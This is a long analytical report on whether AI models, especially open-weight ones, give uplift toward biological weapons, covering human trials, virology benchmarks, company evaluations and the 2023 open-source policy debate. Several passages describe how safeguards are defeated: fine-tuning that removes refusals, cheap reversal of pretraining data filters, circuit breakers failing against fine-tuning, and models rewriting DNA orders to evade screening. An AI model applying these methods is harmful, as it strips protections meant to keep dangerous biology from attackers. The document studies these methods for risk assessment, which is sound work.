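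Critics of the AI companies often suspect that such warnings are advertising. Anthropic does benefit if customers think its models are powerful and if governments restrict its open competitors. But stricter safeguards also cost money and irritate legitimate users, so its commercial incentives are mixed. Walsh saw no easy way to avoid the conflict of interest. Trials are expensive, and companies that pay for their own will always look biased, while independent researchers may not get access to unreleased models or to versions without refusals.

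OpenAI soon moved in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company's head of safety systems expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, by December OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm.

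### Large gains at the computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, published the clearest positive result in February 2026. They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who had several of the best models of mid-2025 got just over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The researchers reported this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and the percentage of right answers was about three and a half times as high.

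Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the scores.

In the trial, ten people without a scientific background did all the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical training did the longer programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants had already tested language models, experience most beginners would lack.

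The exception among the eight sets was a long virology exercise, in which people without AI scored 58% and people with it 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this left people to read the source rather than search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky. If it is right, much of the models' help in the other sets was in finding and choosing sources. That would support the argument about ease of access, but it would also mean that someone who already has the right paper may gain little.

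Zhang and colleagues wanted governments and developers either to show that models don't make dangerous biology much easier or to add far stronger guardrails. Yet about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the existing guardrails, and the main models in the trial were closed. If closed models helped that freely in 2025, publishing the weights of an equally good model would have added less help than the uplift implies.

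### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a trial in which people did the work by hand. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Using harmless substitutes, they attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

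Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. One group could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that the assessors did not know whose they were.

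Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.759). No single task showed a significant difference across all participants either, though AI users did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 63% without, a significant difference.

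People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an upper limit of about 2.4.

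Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had used an example in his risk model where AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus from 1% to 11%. That elevenfold increase is far outside the range that Hong and colleagues found for mid-2025 models. Specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated, predicting before the results were known that 12% of internet users and 27% of AI users would finish the core tasks.

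The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but did much worse on the DNA task, where they often proposed the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Participants with AI came to think less of it over the weeks, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

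This trial is the best evidence so far on tacit knowledge, and it only partly supports the sceptics, who had expected hands-on skill to be the main barrier. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. The DNA and virus tasks stopped most people. At least in the DNA task, much of the difficulty was in choosing the right materials, a knowledge problem that better models could plausibly solve.

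The experiment was easier than real life because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly and practised the steps as separate tasks. It may have understated what AI can do, because 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed much.

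Readers have drawn different but accurate conclusions from the result. Transformer emphasised that models did not significantly help, while *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing models' refusals, stressed the many failures in both groups and concluded that AI might still provide some uplift.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, warns against directly comparing uplift in written tests with uplift in laboratory work. It recommends that future trials measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. The Zhang and Hong trials used similar models and similar kinds of novices in the same year, but AI users had a large advantage at the computer and one too small to detect reliably in the laboratory. A developer who tests only written plans could therefore considerably overstate the danger.

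### What averages can hide

An attack needs only one competent person, whereas trials mostly report how a typical participant did. Suppose a model enabled one person in 500 to succeed who would otherwise have failed. A group of 77 would have about an 86% chance of including no such person, in which case the trial would show no effect. Among the 20 million people with science or engineering degrees in Righetti's risk model, the same rate would mean 40,000 more people able to do the work.

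Larger trials would help only up to a point, because no one can recruit enough people to measure very rare effects. Researchers can look at the best participants as well as the average, as OpenAI did when it counted high scores. But a single outstanding result, such as that of RAND's best team, may owe more to the participants than to the model.

The choice of participants also matters. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people than about novices, for instance a resentful virologist who uses AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, but only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse. The largest laboratory trial recruited only beginners, so it provides almost no evidence about how much AI would help skilled people.

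### The forecast of two to three years

Amodei's July 2023 forecast put the danger between July 2025 and July 2026, and the laboratory trial happened to take place at the start of that period. Its participants had the best models available, with the biological filters off, but the models did not supply all the missing pieces. They gave wrong answers at an important step, and about 95% of the people using them failed to finish even the simplified core tasks. The danger had not arrived for beginners doing laboratory work by the start of the forecast period.

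The forecast did much better on written tasks. In 2023 and 2024, researchers could not show that models improved people's plans more than slightly. By 2025, novices with models were outscoring experts on several written tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would give serious help. These results count in Amodei's favour, because his forecast was about the knowledge models would supply, and he spoke of a "substantial risk" that they would supply all of it.

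The end of the forecast period is harder to judge. Models improved a great deal between the summers of 2025 and 2026, so a null result from older models can't show what a beginner could do with newer ones.

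## Tests of later open-weight models

The people who warned about open weights in 2023 were mostly worried about future models. Developers have since released open models far more capable than those available then. Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so most evidence about these newer models comes from exams given to the models alone. The best open models now score well above human specialists on several biology exams, including one on laboratory work with viruses.

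### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Its questions describe practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as a failed experiment. Virologists wrote them so that nobody could simply look up the answers, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

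The strict marking partly explains why experts score so low. In the format SecureBio recommends, a question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every true one and no false ones to get any credit. Someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time will get a six-statement question right only about 21% of the time, if the errors are independent. At 90% per statement, the figure rises to about 53%. A model that scores more than twice as high as the experts may therefore be only moderately better at judging each statement.

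OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists on the test, according to Transformer, and Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who worked on the test, was surprised that a model did so well on something that seemed to require years of lab work. He came to think that people call such knowledge tacit partly because they need long experience to hold so many scattered facts in their heads, whereas a model doesn't.

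A high score does not show that a model provides uplift, because the test gives the model a clear description of the problem, while a beginner might not notice that anything was wrong or know which details to mention. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices often did worse than the models they were using. The test also ends when the model has answered, so it doesn't measure whether anybody could carry out the advice or obtain a laboratory to do it in. Ho and Berg conclude that a poor score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous.

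The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this. Its participants used leading models from the same period as o3, yet they completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, however, Greenblatt put the chance that o3, used as effectively as possible, could substantially help amateurs at perhaps 35%. He pointed out that no public test ruled this out.

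Some older exams are much easier to game. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), one of the most widely used, offers four answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

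Developers had usually tested the version they were about to release, with its refusals intact. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead tried to build the most dangerous version they could. They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable, and then trained it further on biology problems and on using a web browser. They assumed an attacker with expertise in AI and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

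Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at long written answers but fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four SecureBio tests, including the virology one, it performed about as well as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High, and Wallace and colleagues thought its release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

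This was a much better test of an open release than the one Meta described for Llama 3.1, because it measured what an attacker could turn the model into. But the training data were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tested whether the altered model helped a person do anything. Wallace and colleagues also did not modify the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 was slightly out of date too, because OpenAI had already begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025. OpenAI was publishing weights just below the High threshold, which its closed models had started to cross.

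Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little. If each new model scores three points higher than the best open model before it, the tenth will be 30 points above the original baseline, yet all ten developers can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

Developers cite each other's open models to justify releasing their own. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justified an open release partly on the grounds that the model performed no better in chemistry and biology than similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Christopher Manning made a similar argument for LLaMA in 2023.

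### Biology scores of Chinese and American open models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a broad comparison from November 2026. The company was about to publish its first open-weight model, Beam, and tested it against twelve others, including eight Chinese ones. These are the results for Beam and for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| SecureBio test | Human experts | Kimi K3 | Beam |
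|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology laboratory work | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% |

The virology scores come from the 107 of the 279 questions that don't require looking at an image. Another Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, scored highest, with 56.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam. All thirteen models beat the experts on human pathogens.

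Reflection AI also tested whether models could redesign DNA orders to get past screening software, a safeguard that many proposals for reducing the risk depend on. The best model averaged 46%. The test used only ten sequences and nobody placed an order, so it is unclear how well a commercial supplier's checks would have worked.

In another SecureBio test, Beam refused about 65% of the high-risk biology requests, while ten of the thirteen models refused 36% or fewer. However, an attacker could remove those refusals.

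Reflection AI then ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only Beam and ten only Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

The trial doesn't support that conclusion. It had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over web search, and Reflection AI does not mention removing the models' refusals in its account of the trial. The one high score should also worry a risk assessor, because an attack needs only one capable person. The trial provides slight evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which is all Reflection AI needed for its official finding that Beam's contribution to biological risk is immaterial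 relative to existing open models.

Governments have published less about biology than about hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, studied GLM-5.2 shortly after its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and did not measure whether its answers were right. It left the model's refusals in place and called the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

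Other official assessments contain even less about biological weapons. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software, scientific knowledge and mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. The best public figures on Kimi K3's capabilities in dangerous biology therefore come from a competitor. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no sign that the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Alibaba had released any information about biological risk tests.

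In April 2026, an independent group compared Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on risks that included biological misuse. Kimi refused fewer dangerous requests than the Western models, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually measure the delay by finding how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. In the spring of 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI estimated a delay of six to seven months in *Open-weight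 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that the gap is closing. None of them covers biology, where the delay may well be shorter than in hacking, at least for textbook knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of exploiting software flaws, it scored 21.4%, against 38.1%. However, the science questions are now so easy for all the leading models that their scores hardly differ.

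Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Even with a delay of eight months, open models would have caught up with both in general ability by March 2026.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons but not new ones. If open models lag behind closed ones in biology by three to eight months, they will match Opus 5.5 sometime between now, December 2026, and May 2027.

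This is a serious reason for concern about open weights, and roughly what the more careful people predicted in 2023. Anthropic can add safeguards to a closed model that reaches a threshold, but nobody can add them to every copy of an equally capable open model. So as safeguards on closed models improve, the marginal risk of open models over closed ones grows, even if the open models don't change.

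This does not show that any open model can help a novice make a weapon. A company may treat a model as past a threshold only as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A model can also match another on coding and mathematics but not in virology, particularly if its developer left dangerous biology out of the training data.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

An attacker who removes a model's refusals can use everything the model learned in training, but must train it further on any subject its developer left out. In 2023, Soice and colleagues suggested leaving out dangerous biology. Two years later, O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran the first thorough test of this idea on language models of a useful size.

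The researchers used a language model to list the key terms in about 24,000 scientific papers on biology that could be misused. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained at most one term and were kept. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version, used for the last part of training, ran the flagged documents through a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

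The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on everything. They tested the models on questions from WMDP, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse on the risky topics. When they evaluated each possible answer separately, without comparing the options, they did no better than chance.

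O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the papers they had kept out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a business might do for its own purposes, also failed to bring back the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid safeguards added after training.

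Filtering appears to do little harm to a model's other abilities. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the strict filter removed over 8% of all documents, many of them surely harmless, and the researchers warned that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were also too weak to be much use to working scientists, who would be the first to notice gaps in a model's knowledge. David Manheim, a risk researcher who spoke to Transformer, would leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of training data entirely. He accepted that this would make models less useful for some research but suspected that it was the right choice.

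A finer filter may preserve more of the related knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their method damaged biology less than removing whole documents did. It also worked better on larger models. Their largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. This result is encouraging, but the best open models are hundreds of times larger.

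A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about risky biology and gave the models the relevant scientific abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, and it prevented the models from using the abstracts in this way. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts, every defence they tried failed.

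This matters because many people now use models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argued that in such cases the model probably offers limited uplift, since attackers could have done the search themselves. This argument repeats the marginal-risk reply of 2023. However, a filtered model may still be able to explain a paper that an attacker could find but not understand.

The protection is also cheap to undo for someone who has the right data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimated that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They had tested similar filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, but retraining on the missing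 sequences restored the ability for about $80, even in the largest model.

By that measure, undoing filtering costs no more than removing the refusals of Llama 2, which Esvelt's group did for about $200. The main obstacle is probably getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the WMDP papers and questions had cost more than $200,000 to create, and thought a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to put together. An attacker who could compile and check such a collection would already know a great deal, so filtering seems more useful against beginners than against trained biologists.

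Removing only part of the biology data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model knew about as much biology as a comparable one trained without the cut. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a stronger method, again using medicine as the stand-in. It combined filtering with steering the model away from the unwanted subject throughout training. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone. If computing costs rose 20-fold too, a $50 attack would still cost only $1,000, but gathering 20 times as much suitable text could be difficult.

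### What the record of misuse can show

As far as Transformer could establish, no one had carried out a biological attack with the help of an AI model, open or closed, by February 2026. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published results from a pilot test in which almost a third of AI responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts. The test dealt with terrorism in general and measured which requests models answer, not what terrorists have done with them.

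The absence of attacks counts against the most alarming predictions. If large numbers of people had been ready to make biological weapons and lacked only guidance, someone would probably have tried by now. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and very few of the recipients have carried out attacks.

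Three years without a deliberate epidemic are little help in choosing between serious forecasters' estimates of the risk. Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without AI and at about 1% with a model that greatly helps science graduates. The chance of getting through three years without one is over 99% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher, so doing so is very weak evidence for either figure over the other. It would be stronger evidence against a yearly chance of 50%, which leaves only a one in eight chance of three years without an epidemic, but few people believed the risk was anywhere near that high.

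Open models only reached the general level of GPT-5.2 in June 2026, so the record for models of that ability covers about six months, not three years. Batalis also counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, whereas researchers who study hacking can learn from a huge number of successes and failures.

Misuse of open-weight models is harder to detect, because the developer has no logs to search for people asking about pathogens. A failed attempt may never be discovered, and if the police hear of one, they may not learn which model the person used or may have reasons to keep it secret. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

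## How open-source developers and academics organised

The developers who objected to the senators' letter in June 2023 did so individually, in comments to reporters. They talked about spam, disinformation and rival models, because the senators had not raised biological weapons. Over the next six months, defenders of open weights published an essay, two open letters and a policy brief, and more than 50 organisations formed an alliance. By then the bioweapon warning had reached the Senate and the newspapers, but most defenders still wrote about competition, transparency and the concentration of power. Only the policy brief addressed the biological claims directly.

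### Howard's case against concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, the founding researcher of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* on 10 July 2023, eight days before Meta released Llama 2. He was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by a group that included many people connected with OpenAI or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that the companies making them might need licences.

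Howard argued that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is useful only for good, just as nobody can build such a computer or pen. A developer required to guarantee safety would therefore have to lock the model away and offer the public a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model, which can do much more, so anyone who wanted money or power would have a reason to steal it or train their own. Howard thought GPT-4 might have cost about $100 million, which most governments and hundreds of companies could afford. Requiring safety guarantees would thus leave the strongest AI with big firms, governments and thieves. He also thought that enforcing the rules would require surveillance of personal computers, since volunteers can pool their machines to train a model.

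He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. He mentioned biology only in passing. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he wrote, securing all those printers would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. This is a sensible point about where to put defences, but the comparison is lopsided, because a government could have stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2 without restricting anyone's computer.

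Howard considered two futures. In one, AI stops improving before it can threaten society, and ordinary liability for misuse is enough. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and leaving it to a few companies would be intolerable. The bioweapon argument mostly concerns a case in between, where a model is far less powerful than that but can explain to a student why an experiment failed. Liability does little to deter an attacker who wants to kill thousands of people, and a company that kept such a model to itself would not gain the kind of power Howard feared. His essay is a serious reply to licensing in general, but it barely addresses this case.

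### The charge that fear served a few companies

By the autumn, critics were accusing the leading AI companies of regulatory capture, or turning rules meant to restrain an industry to the advantage of its biggest firms. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's AI lab and ran a fund for AI startups, worried that "overhyped dangers" would lead to reporting and licensing rules that crushed open source (quoted in Le, 2024, *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*). In a post on X in late October, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

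This argument has some merit. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than startups can, and Altman had asked Congress for licensing. But Bengio and Russell had no model to sell, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners".

Ng was also arguing mainly about human extinction. The Press Herald reported that he had a hard time seeing how it could happen and regretted not pushing back harder against the fear of it. Someone could agree with him entirely and still worry about an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

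Four days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter of protest. Its signers included the firm's two founders, LeCun, the game programmer John Carmack, and the heads of the coding company Replit, the e-commerce company Shopify and the French AI company Mistral. Tobi Lütke of Shopify had just tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", but the letter's requests were milder. Colin McNamara, an engineer who says he signed it, summarised it in *Open Source AI* (2023). By his account, the signers thought the order's definitions were too broad and wanted to keep talking with the administration. His summary covers innovation, security and military strength, but not biology.

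Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made a longer case to the Senate on 6 December, at a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, did not mention biological weapons, though they would have been an obvious subject. He complained that people were predicting the end of humanity with little or no data. He argued that restricting open source would leave software flaws undiscovered, hand AI to large corporations, deprive academics of tools they could not afford to build, and help China catch up.

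Casado also told the senators that the AI industry had solved the "black box" problem and that people could now explain how models reach their conclusions. The letter to Biden contained the same claim. Casado and Carmack later admitted that it was false, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. The error embarrassed people who had accused their opponents of ignoring evidence, and it weakened their argument about security. Thousands of programmers can find bugs in open-source code by reading it, but nobody can tell from reading a model's weights whether the model can give instructions for growing a virus. Finding out requires testing the model, which few of the people who download it have the expertise to do.

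### Mozilla's joint statement

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit began. The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary technology. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

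They asked for investment in many forms of openness, hoping this would support independent research, help regulators monitor large AI systems and make it easier for new companies to enter the field. They did not ask for any particular law, discuss any particular threat or mention biology.

The statement eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The first 82 names include LeCun and Ng, three people from Mistral, two from EleutherAI and eight affiliated with Mozilla. Many others had no obvious stake in selling AI, among them the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. None of the 82 listed a biosecurity organisation as their affiliation.

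A group this varied could probably have agreed only on a general statement. The signatories said they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models. The statement is therefore good evidence that support for openness went well beyond Meta and its investors, but it is a weak reply to the bioweapon argument.

In a joint letter in March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged "great caution" over any regulation of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

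### The Stanford brief's answer on biology

The academics' reply grew out of a workshop that researchers at Princeton and Stanford held in September 2023. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy institute, the workshop was meant to address questions that elected officials were raising about open models, including the demand that Meta explain the release of LLaMA. Ten of the researchers then wrote a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023), published on 13 December. The brief centred on marginal risk, which Kapoor and others developed into a full framework two months later.

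They gave biology one paragraph. They called the evidence weak, because studies that found "dangerous" information in the output of language models had not acknowledged that the same information was on Wikipedia and in a report from the National Academies. An attacker would still need equipment, expertise and laboratory experience. They thought it might therefore be best to intervene at a later step in making a weapon, and gave as an example the executive order's plan to strengthen checks on people who buy synthetic DNA.

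The point about laboratory work was reasonable, and the 2025 trial of novices partly supported it. The claim about Wikipedia is less convincing. They linked to a general article on influenza pandemics and reported no test of whether someone could get as far with such sources as with a chatbot. They also did not answer Amodei's claim that some of the steps could not be found through Google, though he had published no data to support it. They did not claim to have shown that the risk was zero, and they noted that researchers were already trying to compare language models with the internet and expected the results to be useful. RAND and OpenAI published their comparisons the following month.

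The brief also found against open models on sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, accepting that open image models had made this abuse substantially easier and that safeguards on closed models worked relatively well. It compared open models with closed ones here, but for biology it compared them only with the internet. A comparison with closed models might still have favoured openness in biology, since the brief warned elsewhere that current safeguards could not withstand determined attacks.

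Their main request was that governments consult open developers before making rules and notice when a rule would hurt them disproportionately. They used the Blumenthal and Hawley proposal as an example. If developers are liable for what others do with a model, the publisher of an open model has to answer for altered copies it can't control. A requirement to watermark AI-generated text would cause a similar problem, because fine-tuning can remove the watermark. These rules would weigh more heavily on open developers, partly because those developers have given up control of their models, which is what worried the people proposing the rules.

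The journal *Science* published a three-page version, *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (2024), the following October.

### The AI Alliance and the interests behind it

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023. Its members included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, fast.ai, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and many universities. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were absent. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, Weiss (2023) presented the alliance as a challenge to the dominant AI companies.

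The founders' six objectives were to encourage open development and to develop safety tests and tools, open models, hardware, training in AI skills, and educational material for the public and policymakers. None of the objectives mentioned biological weapons. Nick Clegg of Meta said members would share tools and knowledge "whether models are shared openly or not", so companies could join without promising to publish any weights.

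Mozilla, EleutherAI and Mistral were not listed as founding members either, although their staff had signed the joint statement five weeks earlier. The "open-source community" consisted of at least four groups that wanted openness for different reasons, though people often spoke of it as a single party to the dispute.

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it could afford to give models away, and a good free model put pressure on competitors who charged for theirs. It could also afford lawyers and safety testers, and it was one of seven companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. Fortune (2023) expected Meta to keep publishing weights while maintaining that it had "considered the security risks".

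Venture investors hoped to profit from startups, many of which could build on a free model instead of paying OpenAI. They particularly disliked licensing and reporting rules. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (2024) that parts of the executive order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". His partner Marc Andreessen also sat on Meta's board, so their interests overlapped with Meta's.

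Nonprofit and volunteer developers, such as EleutherAI and the German group LAION, had little to gain financially and were the most vulnerable to liability, because one lawsuit could shut them down. But they could not afford to train the largest models, so a rule covering only the most expensive ones would have applied to Meta but not to them.

Academics wanted to study models, and some of that work, such as examining how a model processes information internally, is impossible without the weights. Seger and colleagues suggested giving approved researchers private access, which would have met part of this need but left scientists dependent on the companies they were supposed to scrutinise.

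### Who paid for the warnings

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. He also reported that Senator Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and that Blumenthal's office had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and had become preoccupied with catastrophic risks.

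The foundation also funded researchers directly. That spring it had granted RAND $5.5 million for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. It had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups that cited the MIT classroom exercise.

Critics thought this created a conflict of interest because the foundation had close ties to companies that sold closed models. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who had signed the Mozilla statement, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in licensing that would entrench the biggest companies.

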